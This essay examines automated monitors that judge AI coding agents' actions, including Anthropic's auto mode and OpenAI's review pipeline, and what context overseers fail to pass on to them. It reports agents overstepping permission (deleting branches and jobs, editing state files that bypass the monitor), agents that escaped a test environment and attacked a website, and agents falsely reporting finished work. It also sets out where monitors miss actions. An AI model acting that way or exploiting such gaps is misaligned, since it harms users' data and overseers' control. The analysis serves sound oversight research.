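# Handing the Monitoring of AI Agents to Automated Systems, and the Context Lost in the Handover

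## How automated monitoring of AI agents works

Automated monitoring of AI agents means using one AI system, in place of a person, to judge what another does. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The *overseer* is the person responsible for what the agent does. The *monitor* is the automated system, usually a language model, that judges the agent's actions in the overseer's place. The *handover* is the transfer of that job from overseer to monitor, along with whatever knowledge the overseer passes on, which is often not much.

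An agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and usually writes out some reasoning for its own use, called its *chain of thought*. It then produces a *tool call*, a structured request for a specific action, such as running a shell command or opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model finishes or stops to ask something. The *transcript* records the user's messages, the agent's own text, the tool calls and their results. Some monitors receive the chain of thought as part of the transcript, while others receive only the user's messages and the tool calls.

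*Context* means everything outside an action that bears on whether the action is acceptable. Some of it, such as the user's request, is in the transcript, but a lot of it never gets there, such as who owns a file, what the team agreed last month, or which unlabeled server everybody leaves alone.

### The shared disk

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up space on her team's shared disk. The agent lists the directories by size, finds a large one untouched for months, and proposes deleting it. The engineer would know whether that directory holds a colleague's only copy of some results, but the monitor has only the transcript, which contains her request, the listing and the delete command.

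Similar incidents have happened. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on a log of agent misbehaviour kept by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In one case, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. In another, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a codebase) from a remote server. Anthropic calls such behaviour *overeager*, meaning that the agent is trying to help with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. It classes honest mistakes separately, where the agent takes a shared resource for a private or disposable one. The disk example could involve either kind of error, and in both cases a monitor would find no sign of bad intent in the transcript.

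### Two ways to be wrong

A monitor that can only allow or stop an action has four possible outcomes. On the shared disk they look like this.

| | The monitor lets the deletion through | The monitor blocks or flags it |
|---|---|---|
| **The directory is abandoned** (acceptable action) | Correct: the disk has room again | False positive: the engineer loses time over nothing |
| **The directory holds the only copy** (unacceptable action) | False negative: the colleague loses the results | Correct: the results survive |

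The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable actions that the monitor blocks or flags, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through. Anthropic has published both for its own monitor. Of 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real sessions, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. Of 52 overeager actions, also from real sessions, it missed 17%, or about nine. The second sample is so small that one more or one fewer miss would change the rate by about two percentage points.

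The two rates have different denominators, so they are easy to misread together. If one action in a thousand is unacceptable (an invented figure for illustration), then 100,000 actions include 100 bad ones, and a monitor with Anthropic's rates stops 83 of them. It also stops about 400 of the 99,900 good ones. Roughly five blocks in six are therefore mistakes, even though the false-positive rate is only 0.4%. Making the monitor stricter would catch some of the 17 bad actions it misses, but it would also stop more good ones.

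### Before the action or after it

A monitor can judge an action before it runs, as a *gate*, or read the transcript afterwards, as a *review*. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a similar distinction for supervision in general. They use "control" for operational measures that act beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for work that mostly comes later and aims to detect failures, repair them or deter future ones. In the case of the shared disk, only a gate can prevent the loss of the results. A review can report the loss afterwards, perhaps early enough for someone to look for a backup.

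Anthropic's gate, called auto mode, is part of its coding agent Claude Code. When the agent lists the directories, fixed rules allow the command without a model checking it, because reading changes nothing. The rules also allow edits to files inside the user's own project. The delete command fits neither rule, so it goes to the monitor, which checks it against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. If the monitor allows the command, it runs. If not, the agent receives the refusal with a reason, and either looks for a safer way or asks the engineer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops relying on the monitor and hands the case back to a person, which is called *escalation*. If nobody is available to ask because the agent is running unattended, the software ends the session.

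OpenAI runs a large review of its own agents, including its coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. Internal Codex sessions skip the first layer, a lightweight screen of the model's internal activity, and start with a reviewing model. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, this model reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn (the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop) and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If something looks wrong, a second model investigates. It can read the agent's earlier history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in isolation to test the evidence.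 For sensitive work, Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes a further stage in which the system compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Automated monitoring can be quick. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. Fifteen minutes is fast for a breach that unfolds over hours, but a delete command takes seconds. The reviewing model might also miss the deletion altogether, because an agent that sincerely believes a directory is abandoned isn't deceiving anyone.

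The advantage of a review over a gate is that it covers the sequence of actions. Moving a directory into a temporary folder and emptying that folder can each look harmless, but together they delete the directory. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes this point about agents that run for hours, days or weeks: each step may be acceptable even when nobody would have approved the combined result. After failures of this kind in internal use, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the entire session as it develops and can pause it and alert the user. Such a review comes too late to stop the action it has just read about, but it acts as a gate on everything after it, so reviews and gates are less distinct in practice than in theory.

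Manheim and Homewood add a condition that is especially relevant to gates. Control requires either limits defined in advance or a human who judges on the spot what is allowed. An engineer who approves each command makes that judgment herself. Once she hands the approvals to an automated system, control depends on the predefined limits, and nobody at Anthropic could have specified in advance which directories on her team's disk are valuable.

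### Why overseers hand the job over

Human overseers can't read everything AI agents do because there are too many sessions, the sessions run too long, and the agents act faster than anyone can read. An overseer with enough time can still read a short session in full.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at a customer company who has started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December, about ten a day. This is a vendor's success story and he is surely not typical, but it gives an idea of how much a heavy user now has to supervise. Without a gate, each session brings requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that these requests present a developer with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that people who face that many tend to stop reading them. Across all users, Claude Code produces 2.6 million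 commits (saved sets of changes to code) a week on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Inside Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck.

Sessions are also getting longer. Anthropic found that the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Most turns are far shorter, and the data come from interactive use, with a person at hand. OpenAI's long-running models can work alone for days, so an overseer who approved actions one at a time would have to be available day and night.

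Speed matters in monitoring because more of what agents do now has direct effects, and a person who reads the logs the next morning is too late to prevent them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They also cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

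Reading transcripts afterwards is slow, even without a deadline. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, warns in *Transect* (2026) that reconstructing what happened from a long transcript can take significant time and subject expertise. The largest public example is the investigation into July's incident, when OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had to go through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A million tokens is very roughly 700,000 words, or fifty hours of steady reading. METR gave much of the reading to AI models, and Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost at around $400,000.

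Srikumar and Nguyen note that automated monitoring has its own costs, because logs must be stored, the monitor needs computing power, and people must still examine what it flags. They recommend monitoring high-stakes deployments closely and the rest lightly. The computing cost can be greatly reduced. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what the light one flagged.

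Some people would restrict the agent instead of monitoring it, by keeping it in a sandbox or allowing it only a short list of tools. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that such restrictions depend on someone having predicted the failure. The shared disk example shows a more ordinary problem. The agent needs permission to delete files on the disk in order to clear it, and once it has that permission, the restrictions do not control which directory it deletes.

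By late 2026, automated monitoring was well past the experimental stage. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's review covers all internal Codex traffic, as well as every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship.

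### What the engineer knows and the monitor lacks

Suppose there are two versions of the shared disk, one where the directory is abandoned and one where it holds the colleague's only copy. The engineer's request, the listing and the delete command are the same in both, so the transcripts are identical. A monitor that reads only the transcript will therefore block the deletion in the same share *q* of cases on either disk. Its false-positive rate on the first disk is *q* and its false-negative rate on the second is 1 − *q*, so the two always add up to 1. A more capable model would not change that total, and retuning would only trade one kind of error for the other.

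Real transcripts usually contain some clues. The listing may include the owner's name or a folder called "final results", and a monitor that uses such clues can bring the sum well below 1, depending on what the transcript contains. Any further reduction requires information from outside the transcript. Someone must have written it down, the monitor must be able to look it up, or the engineer must be asked.

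The monitor could block deletions to be safe. If a fraction *p* of such directories hold an only copy, blocking does less expected harm than allowing the deletion whenever *p* times the harm of losing the results exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a needless interruption. If losing the results is as bad as a thousand needless interruptions, blocking is better once *p* passes about one in a thousand. This rule is sensible for any single deletion, but applied to all of them it stops nearly every deletion on every shared disk, and the engineer has to answer the prompts she had handed over to the monitor.

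For many actions, the engineer's extra knowledge makes no difference. A command that lists files is fine no matter who owns them. The monitor should block an agent that tries to send secret keys to an unknown outside address, whatever led to the attempt, which is why Anthropic argues that its monitor doesn't need to see the file or web page behind it. The engineer's knowledge matters only when a missing fact would change the decision to allow or block an action.

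## What people fail to pass on when they hand over

The engineer with the shared disk could settle most doubtful deletions in seconds. If someone asked her how, she would probably mention one or two facts and leave out most of what she had used. She could tell the monitor some of the rest in a sentence. Some she could explain only by going through cases, and some she couldn't put into words at all.

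### Seven kinds of knowledge

| What the overseer knows | On the shared disk | How she could pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the task | A simulation starts tonight and needs 200 gigabytes | In a sentence |
| The limits of permission | She may clear her own team's folders, but a visiting group also uses the disk | In writing for the clear cases, by examples at the edges |
| Facts about the environment | The large directory holds a colleague's only copy, and nobody backs up this disk | In writing, one fact at a time, if she thinks of them |
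| Past incidents | Last spring someone emptied a folder named "old" and lost a student's data | As a story, though it takes examples to show what counts as a similar case |
| Unwritten norms | Nobody deletes the files of a colleague on leave without messaging first | Mostly by examples; she may notice the norm only when someone breaks it |
| The cost of each error | Losing the results would cost months, a full disk an afternoon | As a rough ranking; the exact trade-off shows only in her decisions |
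| Whom to ask | The colleague ignores email, but the lab manager knows whose data is whose | In writing, until somebody changes jobs |

These kinds of context overlap (the rule about colleagues on leave probably began as an incident), but they get lost for different reasons. The purpose is the easiest to write down, and people leave it out because it is obvious to them. A monitor told that 200 gigabytes were needed could at least detect that deleting a two-terabyte directory goes far beyond that. Individual facts about the environment are easy to write down too, but the engineer knows thousands of things about that disk and can't tell in advance which handful will matter to a deletion.

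The severity of each error is harder to pass on. To weigh losing the only copy of some data against interrupting someone needlessly, the monitor needs a ratio between the two harms, and hardly anyone can state one. But if the engineer judges twenty imaginary deletions, she will allow some and stop others, and her choices will imply a rough ratio.

Doctors in training notice the same gaps when they take over patients at the end of a colleague's shift. *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* collects their suggestions for what a handover should contain, including "Things NOT to change overnight" and the name of the person to call if something goes wrong. One trainee recalled a handover that left out whether a patient wanted to be resuscitated, which caused confusion when the patient became unstable in the night. In the engineer's terms, the trainees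 were missing a limit on what they were permitted to do, someone to ask, and a plain fact.

### Knowledge the holder cannot state

The engineer may also glance at a directory listing and feel sure it is somebody's real work. If asked why, she might point to the file sizes, or to file dates that cluster before a conference deadline. A monitor that followed only those clues would misjudge some listings that she gets right.

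Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this *tacit knowledge*. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that people know more than they can tell. His standard example was that we can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say which features we went by.

The sociologist Harry Collins later complained that the term lumped different things together, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divided it into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because they are keeping it secret, assume the other person already has it, or don't realise that it matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body. A cyclist can't explain how she balances, but a physicist can, and someone could build a machine that does it. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living among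 its members. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, where the right move depends on conventions that vary between cities.

Most of what the monitor doesn't know about the shared disk is relational knowledge. The engineer could say that the directory holds the only copy of its data, but she hasn't. This is fairly encouraging, because a note or a well-placed question could recover the information. But people can have relational knowledge without realizing it, even when they want to share what they know. In the early 1970s Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new laser design and found that none succeeded using published papers alone. The successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

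The norm about colleagues on leave is partly collective knowledge. "Message them first" is easy to write down, but the engineer knows she can ignore it when the disk is about to fill, the files are obviously temporary, and this colleague wouldn't mind. Writing down the exceptions as well wouldn't be enough, because they would soon need exceptions of their own. Collins has long doubted that machines could acquire collective knowledge, since they take no part in social life. Language models weaken that argument somewhat, because they have learned a great deal about general custom from human-written text. A model can recognise without a briefing that destroying a colleague's work is bad, but it has no information about how this team treats this disk unless someone has written that down where the model can read it.

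### Why the sender doesn't notice

A handover tends to feel complete to the person giving it, so they don't notice what they have left out and can't add it.

In her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford University, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name each song. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but listeners recognised only 3 of 120, or 2.5%. A tapper hears the melody in her head while she taps and finds it hard to imagine the taps without it. Tapping leaves out nearly everything that makes a song recognisable, so we can learn little from the size of the gap about ordinary handovers, where the sender can use words.

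Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, looked for the same error in a children's hospital in Chicago. They studied interns (first-year doctors) who handed over their patients to other interns after a long shift. Right after each handover, interviewers asked the outgoing intern to predict which points the incoming intern would list as most important for each patient, and with what reasons. About an hour and a half after the handover, they asked the incoming intern for the actual list. The analysis covered 19 pairs of interns and 72 patients.

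The abstract says that the most important piece of information failed to get across 60% of the time. Arora's *Informational Packet on Handoff Work*, which reprints the full paper, shows that this figure combines two failures. Incoming interns didn't mention the item at all for 40% of patients, and for another 20% they mentioned it but didn't rank it first. Outgoing interns expected them to name 2.6 important items per patient, but they named 1.6. When outgoing interns had given a reason for an item, incoming interns failed to mention the reason 60% of the time.

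Neither the outgoing nor the incoming interns noticed what the handover had left out. The incoming interns rated how well it had prepared them at 8.8 out of 10, higher than the outgoing interns had guessed. Interns did no better later in the year, when they had more experience.

The interns conveyed some types of information better than others. They successfully passed on tasks 65% of the time and if-then instructions 69%, but background knowledge only 38%. The colleague's only copy and the engineer's reason for wanting the space are both background knowledge. If she briefs the monitor the way the interns briefed each other, she will probably convey "free up some room on the disk" and "ask me if you're unsure" better than either of those.

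This was a small study in one hospital, and it didn't measure harm to patients. Another weakness is that the incoming intern may have known things he didn't think to list. But the conditions were better than usual. The handover took place in a dedicated room with senior doctors present, and the interns could consult the written version even during the interviews.

The comparison between an intern and a monitor is also imperfect. An intern may forget what he heard at the handover, whereas software can give the monitor the full text of the engineer's briefing for every decision. But the engineer, like the outgoing intern, may still believe the briefing conveyed more than it did.

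Familiarity seems to make that mistake worse. Arora describes an "egocentric heuristic", in which speakers assume that listeners share their information, and notes that it is stronger when the two know each other better. Nurses quoted in *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units* said one reason they left things out was that the same patients came in all the time and everyone knew them. An engineer who has spent weeks explaining her project to an agent may well feel that she has also explained it to the monitor, which perhaps started this morning with no information about the project.

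Sometimes the sender doesn't know what the receiver's job requires. In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, nurses who take over patients after surgery reported that some of the people briefing them lacked the relevant information or didn't understand what they needed to pass on, and that many handovers dwelt on irrelevant details. Similarly, few engineers know what a monitor needs to judge a delete command.

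### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The platform had two pumps, one running and one on standby, that returned condensate, a liquid mixture of light hydrocarbons, to the oil pipeline. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, workers isolated Pump A for maintenance that morning, removed its pressure relief valve for inspection, and closed the open pipes with metal plates. The valve's place was out of sight in the module above the pump, and the plan was to refit it during the same shift.

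That night the crew tried to start Pump A without knowing that the valve was missing. *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a bulletin from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, explains that the two shifts discussed the pump work at the changeover, but nobody mentioned the relief valve. Nobody had entered it in the control-room or maintenance log either. Some workers already knew that handovers and log entries on the platform were inadequate.

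The public inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cullen, concluded that condensate had most likely escaped through one of the plates. As little as 30 kilograms in thirty seconds may have been enough for the first explosion, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*. Little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived, so the inquiry had to reconstruct events from witness accounts and expert opinion. Other things went wrong besides the handover. CCPS lists failures of design, training and emergency response, and notes that staff didn't follow the work-permit procedure consistently.

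The outgoing shift did talk about the pump, so the night crew had no obvious reason to think that something was missing from the handover. Looking at the pump wouldn't have helped much, because the plate was hard to see from there, as AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* notes. A monitor that reads a directory listing is in much the same position, because the listing can be accurate while the fact that matters is somewhere else.

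### What a fixed structure recovers

Hospitals have tried to reduce such losses by giving every handover the same parts. One widely tested scheme is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the incoming doctor summarises what she has heard so that the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

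Doctors rarely summarise a handover back without being prompted. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, all the participants asked questions when receiving a handover, but only one summarised the information back, and only for one patient. When giving handovers, they included about 52% of the information that experts considered essential, and the experts judged more than 60% of what the participants said to be unnecessary. These percentages are rough because experts disagree about what is essential, but they suggest that longer handovers would not solve the problem.

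In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues compared medical errors before and after they introduced I-PASS at nine hospitals, across 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (errors that harmed a patient) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Adverse events that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

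Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Harm that nobody could have prevented (the last row) did not fall, and better handovers shouldn't affect it. If it had fallen too, healthier patients or sloppier record-keeping might have explained the other improvements.

The trial had no randomised control group, so other changes at the hospitals may account for part of the improvement. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At the other three, handovers improved but error rates did not clearly change. I-PASS also came with workshops, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the receiver's summary. More than three quarters of the original error rate remained, though many of those errors had nothing to do with handovers. Medication errors, the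 largest group, barely changed.

The follow-up was larger but had a weaker measure of harm. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, introduced the scheme at 32 hospitals and asked doctors in training how many of their patients had suffered from a bad handover. Reports of harm fell by 47%, with major events falling from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year. The doctors knew about the programme and could report only the failures they had noticed, and Chang's interns were poor at noticing them. Several of the researchers also hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed and had independent statisticians analyse the data.

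The evidence that doctors changed how they hand over is stronger, because senior doctors watched them do it. The share of observed handovers in which the receiver gave a good summary rose from 31% to 83%. After months of coaching, though, about a third of the observed spoken handover sessions still didn't reliably include all five parts.

Better handovers don't always lead to measurable improvements in patients' health. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 electronic handovers and found improvement in eight of nine targeted elements, still present after 18 months. They found no significant change in readmissions or urinary tract infections. Many other factors affect those outcomes, so a modest benefit from better handovers could easily go undetected.

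The parts of I-PASS probably catch different mistakes. A summary by the receiver exposes anything she has misheard or misunderstood, but not what the sender never said. On Piper Alpha, the night crew could have correctly repeated everything they had heard about the pump and still started it. A form with a line for "parts removed and not yet refitted" would have been more likely to catch the omission, because someone would have had to fill it in or leave it visibly blank. A written policy for a monitor could include a similar line for files that exist nowhere else. But someone has to think of adding the line, and often people do so only after an accident.

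### The argument from missing repair channels

Colleagues can also repair a misunderstanding after the handover. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people can't rely on this with AI agents. They start from the management writer Peter Drucker's account of delegation, in which a manager sets goals and limits, leaves the subordinate alone, and assesses the result. They say this works because the manager and subordinate share an understanding that either can check.

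They mainly mean *distal reasons*, which are the plans, commitments and institutional norms behind an action, as opposed to its immediate, *proximal* reason. On the shared disk, the proximal reason for the deletion is that the disk is full. A distal reason against it might be that the team keeps any data a published result depends on. An agent can respond perfectly to the proximal reason and still miss the distal one.

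Baum and colleagues argue that people pass on distal reasons in several ways. A subordinate learns them through professional training and from working in the organisation. His manager can ask whether he sees why something matters, and can correct his understanding in conversation if it drifts. An AI agent has had no professional upbringing and inherits no tacit organisational knowledge, and there is "no guarantee that conversation will recalibrate its underlying dispositions". They conclude that the person in charge must make her distal reasons explicit before the agent starts work.

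They call the resulting document a *normative agenda*. It states the purposes of the task, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the wider considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand control back. It has no separate heading for plain facts about the environment, which is odd because those facts are often what gets left out.

Baum and colleagues wrote about agents, but their argument also applies to monitors, since the engineer is delegating to a second AI system with the same gaps in its background. The argument has a weak point in both cases. If some of the engineer's knowledge is tacit in Polanyi's sense, telling her to make it explicit doesn't replace the missing channels. Baum and colleagues recognize this and don't ask for a complete agenda. They expect her to learn what belongs in it by inspecting what the agent has done.

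One example is an agent that handles a research leader's appointments. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a taken slot or a late request. Over a week, though, it disproportionately declines students asking for supervision. The research leader had never written down that students come first, and may not have known how strongly she felt about it until she saw the pattern.

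For appointments that is a reasonable way to learn, because she can apologise and rebook. But if the engineer learns her team's norm about deleting the only copy of a file by inspecting a completed deletion, she has learned it too late. It would be safer for her to review proposed deletions that the monitor has not yet allowed, though this would take up some of the time she had hoped to save.

The comparison also overstates how well people pass on context to each other. Chang's interns had every channel that Baum and colleagues list. They had similar training, worked in the same hospital, sat in the same room and could ask each other anything, yet they still left out the key item for 40% of patients. People can clear up a misunderstanding by talking only if one of them suspects it. An engineer who briefs a new colleague about the disk may forget to mention the only copy just as easily as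 one who briefs a monitor, though the colleague is more likely to learn about it later, for example over lunch or by overhearing the data's owner complain.

### What a monitor's answers show

The engineer can talk to a monitor too, if its developer lets her. Suppose she asks whether it understands why deletions on this disk need care, and it replies that other people use the disk and that deleted files may be unrecoverable. That answer would be reassuring from a colleague, but it is weak evidence from a language model, which could probably have given it before she briefed it.

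She learns more by asking the monitor to repeat her instructions in its own words and apply them to a case. If she wrote "you may clear the team's folders" and the monitor concludes that it may allow deletions anywhere on the team's disk, she has found a misreading and can reword the instruction. This check works like the receiver's summary in I-PASS and, like that summary, doesn't reveal what she left out.

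An explanation of a past decision deserves more suspicion. The monitor may report that it blocked a deletion because the directory belonged to someone else, when it actually reacted to the directory's size or to the word "results" in its name. Baum and colleagues accept that a system's reasons can faithfully explain its behaviour, but only if its outputs respond to those reasons. In the philosophical literature they draw on, the test is whether the system would behave differently if the reason were different.

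To run that test, the engineer takes a transcript in which the agent proposes to delete a directory and makes a copy that differs only in the owner's name, so that the directory is hers in one version and belongs to a colleague on leave in the other. She gives both to the monitor several times, since its answers may vary. If it allows the deletion equally often in both versions, ownership isn't affecting its decision, whatever explanation it gives. If it allows the deletion less often when the directory belongs to her colleague, she has evidence that ownership affects its decision, which its explanation alone couldn't give her. A monitor is easier to check this way than a colleague, who would soon notice he was being tested and would have other work to do.

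The test cases should be full transcripts. Baum and colleagues cite a finding by Kilov and colleagues that language models handle clearly presented ethical problems well but struggle to pick out the morally relevant details in noisy material. A monitor might correctly answer "should the agent delete a colleague's only copy?" and still overlook the colleague's name on line 140 of a listing.

A monitor's promises are even less reliable. If the engineer tells the monitor always to ask before it allows the deletion of an absent colleague's files, it will very likely agree. But the correction will affect what it does tomorrow only if she or the software stores it where the monitor will read it, or if someone trains the model on it. Baum and colleagues also point to a study by Shapira and colleagues, in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise.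 Monitors may be more accurate than those agents, which were describing their own work, but it would be prudent to check whether the monitor follows the correction in a new case.

Probably the most useful thing the engineer can do is ask the monitor what information it would need before allowing a deletion on this disk. A capable model's questions should cover who owns the directory, whether a backup exists and when anyone last used the files. The question about backups might remind her of the colleague's only copy. Such questions work well for gaps that are common to shared disks, because people have written about those at length. They are much less likely to uncover the unlabeled server that everybody leaves alone. Nothing would prompt the monitor or the engineer to mention it, and she could run a hundred paired tests on directories without finding it.

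## What the monitor sees, and how it misreads permission

A monitor is limited by the engineer's briefing and by which parts of the transcript its developer lets it receive. In the shared-disk example, auto mode's monitor would receive her request and the agent's delete command but not the directory listing, because Anthropic removes the results of tool calls. If the colleague's name is on line 140 of that listing, even a more attentive monitor would miss it. Anthropic removes tool results partly because the monitor made more mistakes when it had them.

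### Which actions the monitor judges

The first two of auto mode's three tiers are its fixed rules for reads and for edits inside the project folder. The first tier also allows any command the user has permanently allowed. Before auto mode existed, many people had set up very broad permissions, such as one for every command that starts Python. A Python script can delete a disk, so auto mode ignores the broad permissions and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic admits that its list of permissions to ignore will never be complete.

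Edits in the project folder, the second tier, skip the monitor because version control keeps the old copies and a developer can review the changes later. Everything else is in the third tier and goes to the monitor, including running shell commands, making web requests, changing files outside that folder and starting more agents.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found a gap in the second tier. The test used 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, that deliberately left the target, the extent or the risk unclear. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. The monitor never judged 93 of these because they were edits to files in the project folder, and 51 of those edits went beyond what the user had permitted. When the agent couldn't find the normal command for a task,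 it often edited the file that recorded the system's state directly. The test probably exaggerates the gap, since few real clusters keep their job list in a project folder, but many projects do contain configuration files that other software later acts on.

### A fast check and a slow one

The monitor is itself a language model. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it published its results in March 2026, and the default is now Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation.

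In the first stage, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow. Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model reads the same input again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Because only that instruction changes, the software can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

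Both stages apply the same written policy, part of which users can edit. Under this policy, the model should judge what a command will actually do, however harmless it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should judge the script's contents, and if the agent chains several commands together, the model should treat them as one action. The model also shouldn't treat an action as authorised just because it serves the user's goal. Whatever the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user approves it, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to fix it.

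Anthropic tested the monitor on three sets of actions.

| | Acceptable actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the actions came from | 10,000 tool calls in employees' real sessions | 52 actions in employees' real sessions | 1,000 synthetic attempts |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage flags about 850 of the 10,000 acceptable actions, and the second stage releases all but about 40 of them. Without the second stage, auto mode would stop about one in twelve acceptable actions, which few people would tolerate.

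But the second stage also releases some of the bad actions that the first stage caught. The miss rate for overeager actions rises from 6.6% to 17%, so more than half of the final misses are actions that the model flagged at first and then let through after reasoning. The second stage releases about 4% of the data leaks that the first stage flagged, compared with about 11% of the flagged overeager actions. This may be because reasoning lets the model find something in the user's messages that resembles permission, and users rarely write anything that resembles permission to send secrets to a stranger. The leaks were synthetic, though, so the rates may differ for other reasons.

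The 17% is a rough figure. If the monitor missed 9 of the 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. (The first-stage rate of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.) Anthropic also tuned the first stage on its set of real overeager actions, and the monitor may do worse on new ones. Anthropic collected the set from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out any overeager action that looked so well authorised that nobody objected. Those are probably the hardest for a monitor to catch.

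Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who read every request carefully. Willison (2026) reports that in a later test with planted commands, auto mode would have blocked 89% of them, far more than the human participants refused. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so the test has little bearing on cases where permission is unclear.

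Each refusal includes an instruction not to work around the block. The agent can still look for a safer way, so a false positive usually leads to only one more attempt. On the shared disk, the agent might offer to compress the directory instead. In most sessions, the refusal now includes only the rule that the action broke, with no written explanation, so the agent has less information to work with. Anthropic also no longer ends unattended runs when refusals reach the limit, and the agent continues without the blocked action. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the monitor lacks context about the user's infrastructure.

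### What Anthropic removes from the transcript

Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision. An overeager agent might write, perhaps sincerely, that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier or that a directory definitely belongs to the user. Anthropic removes the tool results because files and web pages can contain instructions planted by an attacker.

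Anthropic also compared this design with two alternatives. The monitor did worse on the overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic attributes this to the extra text making the transcript harder to follow and giving the agent's version of events more chance to sway the decision. When the monitor was given only the tool calls, without the user messages, it missed the fewest bad actions. But it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, as one would expect, since it had no information about what they wanted.

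This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic didn't publish the figures, and on a set of 52 actions, three or four extra misses would look like a clear decline. Anthropic also describes adding the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so we can't tell which of them made the monitor worse. The agent's messages might have misled the monitor while the tool results helped it a little.

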